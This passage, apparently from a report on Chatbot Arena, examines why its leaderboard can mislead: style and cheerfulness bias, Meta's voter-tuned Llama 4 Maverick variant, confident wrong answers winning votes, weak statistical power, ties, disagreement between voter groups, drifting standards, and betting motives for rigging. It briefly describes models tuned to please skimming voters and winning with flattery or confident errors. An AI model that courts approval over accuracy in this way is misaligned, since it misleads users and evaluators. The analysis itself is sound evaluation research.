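Adjusting for tone and emoji lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7. A cheerful tone still had a positive effect when the researchers left formatting out. Arena notes that the study has the same weakness as style control. A model may sound more positive on tasks it does well, so some of the votes attributed to cheerfulness may be votes for quality.

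Arena said it would soon add this correction to every category of the leaderboard. However, the style control that Huang and colleagues modelled on Arena's in October 2026 uses only the original four features. Under that version, developers can no longer gain much from headings or bold type, but they can still gain from warmth and enthusiasm. Neither this version nor Arena's has a term for flattery or unjustified confidence.

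### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That score was higher than GPT-4o's and slightly lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the model on Arena was not the one Meta had released for download.

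The difference was easy to see when Surge AI asked the Arena version for the time. It replied with bulleted options, bold text and emoji instead of a straightforward answer. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) brought the matter to a wider audience within days of the release.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, it said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. According to heise online, Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on benchmarks, but nobody disputed that the version on Arena was a special one.

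Arena also tested the version that the public could download, which ranked 32nd, The Decoder reported in an update on 12 April. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but style may not explain all of it, because the two versions may also have differed in the quality of their answers. The drop still shows how much a developer could gain on Arena by adapting a model to its voters.

On 27 May 2025, Arena published a policy that allowed only publicly available models on the leaderboard, which ruled out listing a non-public version as had happened with Maverick. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. But developers could still test several unreleased variants anonymously, and Arena would share each variant's rating and up to 20% of the votes with them.

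A developer could use that information to learn which style of answer wins and release the variant that uses it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that undisclosed private testing, selective publication of scores and unequal access to Arena's data let some developers fit their models to the platform. The released model's score is then legitimate under Arena's rules, but the model may have partly learned to please voters who skim the answers.

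### Wrong answers that win

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers can see at a glance that an answer is short or ungrammatical, but to spot a factual error they have to know the fact or look it up.

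Surge AI reported in a post from around January 2026 that it had examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer gave the wrong moment for a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. In another, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan could overflow the round one.

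The examples are convincing, but the 52% is hard to interpret because the post does not explain how Surge AI chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties. If the judges could choose only A or B, they would disagree with coin flips half the time, so 52% would mean that Arena's votes were no better than random. That would be hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which visitors agreed with careful experts on about three-quarters of battles, or with the steady advantage of stronger models in Arena's records. If the judges could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", they might often disagree with a visitor who had a slight but sincere preference.

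The founding paper's check was easier because it compared a strong model with a weak one, and experts would probably disagree with visitors more often when the models are close. Still, the post presents its figure under the heading "52% Wrong", although a disagreement doesn't by itself show that the vote was wrong. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells the work of paid annotators to AI developers, who need it less if free votes are good enough. Arena does not appear to have replied publicly to the post.

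Style control would not correct the vote on the cake pan question if both answers had the same length and formatting, because every style difference *z* would be zero. The wrong answer would keep its full credit. Someone would have to work out the size of the pans to catch the mistake, and Arena doesn't ask its visitors to do that.

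## Arbitrary choices between similar answers

Even a visitor who reads both answers closely may find no firm reason to prefer one, and so may vote arbitrarily. This happens for at least three reasons. Arbitrary votes split evenly between the two answers, which is not always the correct result.

Sometimes the two answers are about equally good. If both models correctly name the capital of Australia in one sentence, a visitor who still picks a winner is choosing at random, and a 50–50 split of such votes is the correct result.

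Other questions have no agreed standard for what makes one answer better. If a visitor asks how to improve the education system, one model may argue for a single reform while the other surveys ten. The same visitor might choose differently from one day to the next. An even split in the votes then accurately reflects undecided opinion, even though the answers are very different.

A visitor may also lack the knowledge to judge the answers. If someone with no legal training asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable and the models disagree, one of them is wrong, but the visitor can only guess, press "tie" or go by appearance. Guesses pull the result towards 50–50, which is an error here because one answer was clearly better. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research on how hard it is to get good judgments from non-experts, but they do not estimate how often Arena's visitors lack the knowledge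 they need.

### Votes needed to separate close models

If model A leads model B by 10 points, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a win rate of 51.4% in decisive votes. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The interval around 51.4% excludes 50% only after roughly 4,600 decisive votes, when the margin falls to 1.4 percentage points.

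Even 4,600 votes are something of a gamble. The recorded win rate is as likely to fall below 51.4% as above it, so the interval will exclude 50% only about half the time. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a stricter standard, a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With δ as the distance of the true win rate from one half, the number of decisive votes is:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

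For a 10-point gap, that comes to about 12,700.

| Gap in points | Win rate | Votes for an even chance of detection | Votes for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 464,000 | 1,270,000 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 | 51,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 12,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 180 | 510 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 45 | 130 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. These figures count only decisive votes between the two models, and few pairs collect that many. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) lists the pairs compared most often in Arena's public log of 1.8 million votes. The top pair had 14,858 votes, nearly half of them ties, so no pair in the log reached 12,700 decisive votes. An April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo was compared with Claude 3 Opus 6,470 times and won only 69 more battles than it lost,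 too few to rule out an even match.

Battles against other models also help rank two similar models, because the Bradley-Terry fit combines all the battles. But comparing two nearly equal models through a third takes about four times as many votes as comparing them directly, for the same precision.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated Arena's first model from its fiftieth in early May 2026. The paper converts this gap to a win rate of 53%, but the 400-point formula gives 57%. Neighbouring models are about one point apart on average, and it would take hundreds of thousands of votes to establish which of two such models is ahead.

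Arena's rank spread allows for this, but a reader who looks only at the raw rank will see an order that the votes can't support.

However, two models can be statistically tied simply because there are too few votes to tell them apart, and Lee argues that people often mistake this for equality. For example, a model whose true win rate against another is 54% is about 28 rating points ahead, but a test with 500 decisive votes would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

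### What a tie means

A visitor with no preference can press "tie" instead of choosing at random. Khosravi and Huo count 35.7% of the 1.8 million votes as ties, including "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses the same log and splits that 35.7% into 18.7% plain ties and 17.0% "both are bad" votes. It reports that the share of "both are bad" votes rose over time.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the models are equally strong, like a draw in chess between a strong player and a weak one. Two ties then affect the scores exactly as one win for each model would, even though two visitors saw no difference in the first case and saw a difference but disagreed about it in the second.

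The chess comparison is questionable because a chess game has no equivalent of an easy question. If a visitor asks for the capital of Australia, a strong model and a weak one will both get it right, and the tie gives almost no information about their abilities. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), using three sets of Arena votes that covered 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search systems and 30,000 between models that read images. For each battle in order, they predicted the result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings.

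Skipping the rating updates for draws improved prediction accuracy by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, even though the predicted battles still included draws. For Bradley-Terry ratings on the search battles, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no improvement, so draws were less useful than other votes.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate 3,000 text prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0 and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0. On the most subjective prompts, visitors were more likely than usual to choose a winner. Counting draws is therefore a poor way to find arbitrary votes, because people often choose a winner on questions of taste.

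Tang and colleagues also found that draws were about equally common whether the models' ratings were close or far apart. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the widest rating gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. They take this as further evidence that draws do not indicate equal skill.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Davidson proposed in 1970, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes, treats a tie as a separate outcome that is most likely between equals. With π = 10^(score/400) for each model and ν for the general tendency to tie, it gives:

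P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

If equal models tie 40% of the time, this formula predicts ties 39% of the time for models 100 points apart, 36% at 200 points and 28% at 400. So even if ties depend on equal skill in this way, their frequency should barely change over the gaps common on Arena. Lee found that ties were concentrated among closely matched pairs, though the analysis covered only 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes.

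Results for individual pairs of models support Tang and colleagues' doubts more clearly. In Khosravi and Huo's table, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were almost level, and 35% of their battles were ties. Meta's Llama 3 70B was well ahead of the smaller Llama 3 8B, yet 48% of their battles were ties. The larger model won about 65% of the votes that weren't ties, which puts it 105 points ahead. Counting each tie as half a win for each model cuts its lead in these battles to 54 points.

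Easy questions can't be the whole explanation, because nearly half of the ties in the log are "both are bad" votes, and a visitor who rejects both answers has probably not asked something too easy. The gain from ignoring draws is small, and Tang and colleagues updated their ratings after each battle, whereas Arena fits all its votes together. Their results give good reason to doubt that a tie always means equal skill, but they do not show that Arena should discard ties.

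### Four students and five criteria

If visitors have no settled preference on open-ended questions, different people should often disagree about the same pair of answers. Raw agreement is a misleading measure of this, because two people flipping coins agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of inter-annotator agreement for groups of three or more, corrects for chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

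*P* is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all items. *P_e* is the share expected if everyone chose at random but used each label as often as the group did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Four annotators form six pairs. If three of them prefer answer A and one prefers B, three of the six pairs agree. If they split two against two, two pairs agree. Suppose 60% of pairs agree over many items and the annotators choose A and B equally often, so that *P_e* is 50%. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.2.

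Zhao and colleagues used this measure in a study of four computer science undergraduates who were keen on language research. The students compared answers to subjective questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", judging five aspects of each answer separately. They had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. The table gives the kappas, which the paper prints multiplied by 100.

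| Models compared | Thesis | Organisation | Reasoning | Perspectives | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The 20 agreement values average about 0.06, barely above chance. If the students chose each answer equally often, even the highest value, 0.27, means that only 64% of pairs agreed. The students were motivated and had clear instructions, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low agreement. Low agreement therefore doesn't identify careless voters, so filters based on agreement fail on such questions.

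With only four annotators, individual values in the table mean little. Four people flipping coins over 20 questions would typically produce a kappa between −0.18 and 0.18. The low average is more informative than a difference such as 0.27 for reasoning in one row and −0.12 in the next.

Kappa can also be low when people mostly agree on the winner, if one model wins much more often than the other. Suppose GPT-4o wins 90% of the judgments against GPT-3.5. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time, so an actual agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11.

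The students also judged separate criteria, whereas Arena's visitors cast one vote on the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues chose separate criteria because earlier studies had found a single overall judgment even less well defined. But people who disagree about an answer's organisation may still agree on which answer they prefer. The two Berkeley experts in Arena's founding paper agreed on 90% of battles, although they were comparing a strong model with a weak one on ordinary prompts. The student study shows how little people may agree on subjective questions, but it doesn't measure how often Arena's voters disagree overall.

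### Near-copies and one score per model

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that visitors to Arena declared ties more often when the two models were related. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of one model and 43% between sizes of one generation, against 35% for unrelated models. But when visitors did choose between related models, their votes were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted, whereas arbitrary choices would split about evenly.

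Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B. Based on how each model did against the same other models, it would be expected to win only 60.3%. These percentages correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 rating points.

In an old example from the theory of choice, a listener chooses between two recordings of the same piece of music, one slightly clearer than the other. Almost everyone who notices the difference will choose the clearer one. If the alternative is a completely different piece, the choice depends on taste, and clarity matters much less. Similarly, two versions of a chatbot may have the same tone, layout and weaknesses, so a visitor's choice depends on the few details that differ.

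In statistical terms, an answer's appeal to a visitor is the model's general strength plus some luck, such as whether the tone suits that visitor. Related models share part of this luck, and it cancels out when a visitor compares them. What remains is less noisy, so the stronger model wins more reliably. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model leaves no room for this, because it has one score per model and the same formula for every pair. Bakshi and colleagues therefore added a multiplier *k*:

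effective gap = k × (a − b)

The rating gap between two models is multiplied by *k*, which is 1 for unrelated models. The estimated value is 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. With a multiplier of 1.37, a 50-point gap between two versions has the effect of a gap of about 69 points, which raises the higher-rated version's expected win rate from 57% to 60%.

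These estimates come from 1.14 million decisive votes. If the researchers count ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Part of the effect for versions therefore depends on how ties are counted, perhaps because visitors who see no difference press "tie" and only those who see one pick a winner. In a newer and much smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they clearly differ from 1, but the set is too small to show that each one does.

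Correcting for family ties hardly changes the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, no model's rank changed by more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so the scores depend mostly on those votes.

The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. On votes that Bakshi and colleagues held back for testing, ordinary scores underestimated the gap between related models by about 9%, measured in log-odds (the scale on which score gaps add up). Direct battles between the two versions avoid this error. In the team's simulations, about 260 direct battles were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while an estimate from battles against other models stayed 2.5 points off, however many votes it used.

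It is less certain why this pattern occurs. The wording and formatting of two answers predicted one-sided voting better than their meaning did, which is consistent with visitors focusing on visible differences between very similar answers. But the same pattern could arise if some groups of visitors like a whole family of models and others dislike it. The main dataset also has only 17 pairs of model versions and 49 pairs of model sizes.

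This makes it harder to assume that votes between similar answers are arbitrary. Two near-copies can be easier to rank than two equally strong models with different habits, because the visitor doesn't have to weigh one kind of merit against another.

### Noise or a finding

Zhao and colleagues do not call arbitrary votes noise because, they argue, if the leading models do equally well on much of what people ask, the scores should reflect it. A visitor who wants help with everyday emails would benefit from knowing that any of ten models would do.

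The opposing concern is that such votes hide real differences between models. Suppose two models are equally good on 80% of prompts, but A wins 64% of votes on the other 20%, which are hard programming tasks. A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 64%, or 52.8%, so its lead of 100 rating points on programming shrinks to about 20 overall. The overall win rate would be the same if four-fifths of voters chose at random and the rest chose A 64% of the time.

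Whether arbitrary votes count as noise depends partly on what the score is for. The 20-point lead would be wrong if the voters were careless. If they were sincere, it accurately measures how much the choice of model matters for the average prompt, but it misleads a programmer who uses the leaderboard to choose a coding assistant.

It also depends on why visitors disagree, which an even split doesn't show. Every visitor may be indifferent, or half may firmly prefer A and half B. Moondra and colleagues argue that much of what looks like noise comes from groups of voters with consistent but conflicting preferences. They report that in about 89,000 Arena comparisons, 72% of decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair of models, although their abstract says nearly two-thirds.

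That figure alone is not evidence of conflicting groups. If A beats B by 64 votes to 36, 72% of the votes cancel, because B's 36 offset 36 of A's. The same would happen if everyone had identical tastes and A gave the better answer 64% of the time. Stronger evidence is that votes agree more within language groups, since this reflects differences between voters.

Zhao and colleagues suggest finding the prompts that best separate models and giving those prompts more weight. *RankLLM* (2026) does something similar for ordinary benchmarks, estimating question difficulty and model ability together from 30 models' results on 35,550 questions across six benchmarks. This works because many models answer the same question. Most Arena prompts receive only one vote, so the platform could estimate how well a type of prompt separates models, but not how well a single prompt does.

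Lee's analysis suggests that the gain might be small. If the difference between two models is spread thinly over many types of prompt, no way of distributing votes among those types does much better than using prompts in the order they arrive. Concentrating votes on a few types helps only when those types contain most of the difference, and Lee found that they usually did not on Arena. It would help a great deal in the programming example above, because all of A's advantage lies in a fifth of the prompts.

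Lee recommends fixed sets of prompts for ranking models with few votes, and argues that MT-Bench, a benchmark with such a set, separates models more clearly than Arena. Results on MT-Bench did vary less from prompt to prompt. But in Lee's table, the median pair is 28.5 percentage points from an even split on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena, which suggests the opposite. The two samples contain different numbers of pairs, so these figures don't establish which one separates models better.

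Giving more weight to prompts that separate models would also change what the leaderboard measures, from performance on the questions people ask to performance on the questions the platform considers revealing. And a prompt may separate models for a bad reason. If one model wins travel questions mainly because it uses more headings, giving those questions more weight would amplify the bias that style control is meant to remove.

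## Voters who differ from one another and change over time

Arena's leaderboard gives more weight to the questions visitors ask most often and to the people who ask the most. Each score averages over different voters, questions and times, so it can mislead even when every visitor reads both answers and votes sincerely.

Suppose English speakers cast 70% of the votes and prefer model A 60% of the time, while Polish speakers cast the rest and prefer model B 65% of the time. A wins 52.5% of all votes and leads by 17 Elo points. If a Polish newspaper then writes about the site and Polish speakers come to cast half the votes, A's share drops to 47.5% and B takes first place, even though neither the models nor anyone's preferences have changed.

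Arena doesn't control its mix of voters. Voting is voluntary, so the votes reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out. More votes make the leaderboard more representative of Arena's voters, who may differ from the public.

### Rankings by language

Arena's public release of 2025 votes doesn't include voters' ages, countries or occupations, so researchers who want to compare groups mostly use the language of the prompt. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept only votes in the four most common languages and on 23 of the models. Of these 37,109 votes, 26,172 (71%) were in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese.

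Moondra and colleagues used the same release, which covers April to July 2025, and fitted a separate ranking for every language, language family, task or combination of these with at least 50 votes. In the language-family rankings, the top five models overall were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions. Grok-4 was third overall but last of 52 in the family that includes Arabic and Hausa. Rankings fitted to one language also predicted that language's votes with much more confidence than the overall ranking did.

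Some of this confidence is unjustified. Fifty votes cannot reliably order 52 models, and the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. In their own example, creative writing in Italian, voters preferred Llama 4 Maverick over GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 over an Amazon model. The software ranked all four models even though nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

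The paper also criticizes the overall ranking because it gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of votes. A 70% chance requires a gap of 147 points, but the whole table spans only 277, and most pairs of models are closer than 147. Even if all voters had identical tastes, a perfect ranking would therefore seldom give the winner a chance that high.

Direct comparisons have the same shortage of votes. In Khalaf and colleagues' data, voters favoured Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash on English prompts (54 comparisons) but favoured Gemini on Polish (17), Russian (10) and Chinese (5) prompts. If two models were equally good, all three smaller groups would disagree with the English one by chance about one time in eight. The data cover 23 models, which make 253 pairs, so some pairs would probably show this pattern by chance.

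A test on votes that Khalaf and colleagues had held back is more convincing. They chose a mix of models to perform as well as possible in the language where the mix did worst. On the held-back votes, this mix served the worst-off language better than a choice based on the pooled votes, but it served the best-served languages modestly worse. Spreading the choice over several strong models also reduces overfitting, so differences between languages may not explain the whole gain.

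When language groups vote differently, the cause may be the model's uneven quality across languages rather than the voters' taste. For example, a model may write good English and clumsy Polish. English and Polish speakers would then both be right about the answers they saw, but the pooled score would not reflect the model's quality in either language.

### Rankings by task

In Moondra and colleagues' study, rankings by task alone were much like the overall ranking, as were rankings by the hour of the vote. However, the task categories were broad, with labels such as "real world" and "specificity", and one prompt could have several labels. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that Arena's rankings for data processing and mathematics differed sharply from its overall ranking, and that rankings for politically contested prompts were unstable.

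Rare tasks hardly affect the overall score. According to *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), requests involving SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes across all prompts. The paper's alternative is a system that predicts a ranking of models for each prompt.

In a test on Arena in January 2025, the researchers used these predictions to choose a model for each prompt. This method scored 25 points higher than the best single model, equivalent to winning about 54% of battles against it. The gain roughly indicates how much people lose by using one model for everything. It may reflect differences in the prompts' language as well as their task, because both can be identified from the prompt.

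### Age and individual taste

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited voters instead of relying on whoever turned up. They work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. They balanced their sample of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and politics, and had them compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns.

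A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second and tenth in those age groups, respectively. Chance explains some of these differences, since each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model. But chance should have affected the age, political and ethnic rankings to a similar degree, so age probably does matter.

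In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 for Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 for Elo scores, where 1 would mean the same order. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most individuals.

There are too few votes to support that conclusion. These users averaged 59 prompts across 20 models, or about six battles per model, which leaves each win rate uncertain by about 40 percentage points in either direction. Both correlations come from the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 is due to the rating method. Bradley-Terry is unreliable with so few votes because it gives no finite score to a model that won every battle.

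### Experts and crowd workers

Comparing two groups of voters is easier when both judge the same answers, which rarely happens on Arena. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses two datasets in which both groups did. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. In a set of human judgments from the benchmark MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts both judged 292 comparisons.

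The two experts on each MultiPref comparison disagreed half the time, so a single expert verdict often depends on the rule for breaking ties. Jha's main analysis avoids this problem by keeping only comparisons on which each group agreed among themselves.

| Dataset | Groups | Comparisons kept | Different verdict, including ties | Opposite winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowd workers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
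| MT-Bench | Authors and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

Across all 10,461 MultiPref comparisons, the share with opposite winners runs from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

Yet in both datasets, experts and crowd workers ranked the six models in the same order. Their disagreements mostly cancelled out, so switching from experts to crowd workers typically changed a model's win rate by only 1.9 percentage points and the gap between two models by 2.6 points. That is far too little to swap two adjacent models in the ranking that were 11.1 points apart, but another pair was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping.

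Jha estimates that changing annotators had a 28% chance of altering the order of these six models. With models spread evenly over the same range, the chance rises to 86% for ten models and above 99.9% for twenty. This calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with only six models. Even so, a shift of 2.6 percentage points corresponds to about 18 rating points, while adjacent models in Arena's top fifty are about one point apart.

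### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The same people may also judge differently over time. This is hard to study with most chatbots, because companies update them without renaming them. But Arena's older log includes many models that stayed the same, such as dated versions (gpt-4-0613, for example) and models with published weights.

The study of rising standards by Chen and colleagues covers 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of such models. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of decisive votes fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose between those periods for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

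Although voters became harsher, "both are bad" rose only from 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models also improved. The average model gained 245 points over that period.

The researchers describe a verdict with a simple threshold model. A voter sees answers of quality *q* and accepts nothing below a threshold *r*:

"both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r

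Suppose a voter would give two answers 5 and 6 out of 10. The voter picks the second answer if their threshold is 5 but rejects both if it is 7, even though they still think the second is better. More rejections of the same two models could therefore mean that the threshold rose, that voters noticed more flaws, or that the answers got worse, perhaps because the prompts became harder. Chen and colleagues count both a higher threshold and closer scrutiny as rising standards, since they can't tell the two apart from the votes. They then tested other explanations.

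| Possible explanation | Test | Remaining rise per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Adjust for language, code, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Use only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 |
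| Changes to the website | Measure the trend between page updates | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different people voting | Compare each voter with their own earlier votes | 1.90 |
| Different people voting | Compare the same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

Voters who arrived later were also harsher. The chance that a voter's first recorded vote rejected both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival. Seeing a strong model did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards depend more on longer experience with AI than on the previous battle.

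The log identifies voters only by a scrambled form of their network address, which makes it harder to track individuals. Several colleagues may share one address, and a returning visitor with a new address looks like a newcomer. The evidence that verdicts became harsher is therefore stronger than the evidence that individual voters became harsher.

### Why inattention is an unlikely cause

In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. More random clicking would have pulled the stronger model's share towards 50%. Voters can choose the better of two answers without an outside standard, so their choices can stay largely the same even as their threshold for an acceptable answer rises.

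The test cannot rule out a small increase in carelessness. Its margin of error includes a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the stronger model's share over the period, the drop expected if about 12% of decisive votes became random. The test also misses visitors who press "both are bad" without reading, because their votes would add to the rise in rejections without affecting decisive votes.

The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, by as much as 9.4 percentage points, but that period had few votes and a small set of early models. People's choices can also change over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some participants' moral preferences shifted enough that AI models trained on their earlier answers predicted their later answers less well in three of four settings.

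### Correcting for a moving standard

Chen and colleagues propose using unchanged models as a reference. If the rejection rate for a model rises from 15% to 22% while the rate for unchanged reference pairs rises by six percentage points, only one point of the model's increase is due to the model itself.

They tested this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. Without a correction, 17 of them appeared to be getting worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. For each model, they then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, although three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

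Unchanged models still receive new prompts, so a fixed set of prompts and answers would be a stricter reference. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters every time which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. They recommend publishing raw and corrected figures together, because people's needs may really have grown, and a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

### Which uses of the votes suffer most

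Changing standards most affect absolute verdicts collected in different periods. If a model's rejection rate rises between 2023 and 2024, a developer without a reference can't tell whether the model got worse or the public got stricter. Training data that mixes verdicts from different periods has the same problem.

Score gaps from different periods are also hard to compare, even when the models are ranked in the right order. Suppose 65% of votes on a pair are decisive, the stronger model wins two-thirds of them, and every other vote counts as half a win for each side. The stronger model then leads by 76 points. If eight percentage points of the votes move from decisive to "both are bad", the lead shrinks to 67 points, even though the stronger model still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes.

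Arena calculates its scores by fitting all the votes together. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that such scores do not adapt when the pattern of votes changes. A running Elo score adapts, but it never settles on a final value.

The votes are most reliable for comparing two models that are far apart in score, when similar visitors judged both over the same weeks. They are much less useful to a Polish speaker choosing between models ten points apart, because the overall score mostly reflects prompts in other languages and a Polish ranking may have only a few dozen votes on that pair.

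## Deliberate vote rigging

Some visitors care more about which model ranks first than about the answers. A high rank on Arena brings a developer publicity. Zhao and colleagues note, for example, that Google's chief scientist used a strong result there to declare a new model a success. A high rank may also help a young company attract customers and investors, and lowering a rival's rank can serve the same purpose.

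People with no stake in any developer can also profit from rigging votes, because prediction markets take bets on Arena's rankings. Kalshi, an American exchange, has offered contracts whose payouts depend on Arena's leaderboard. Its competitor Polymarket has a market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. It pays out on whichever company holds first place on Arena, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.

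A fraction of a point can therefore decide a bet. Under Kalshi's terms, changes to the leaderboard after a contract expires do not count, so a rigger would only have to hold the rank until then. The bet would still pay if Arena later found and removed the false votes.

The sums bet on AI models are large enough to tempt someone to rig votes. Raab (2025), in the newspaper Mint, put trading across AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025. A day trader legitimately made $10,000 in a few hours that month after noticing that others had misread a ranking site as good news for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kalshi's volume of AI trades had grown tenfold since the start of that year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*. The market on the top model of November 2026 drew about $1.95 million across Kalshi and Polymarket, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the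 race for November's best AI model*.

Some markets restrict who may trade. Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* lists rules that exclude employees of the organisation supplying the result and anyone with important non-public information. A person who had cast hundreds of false votes would arguably have such information, but the exchange could enforce the rule only if it found out about the votes.

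### Known cases

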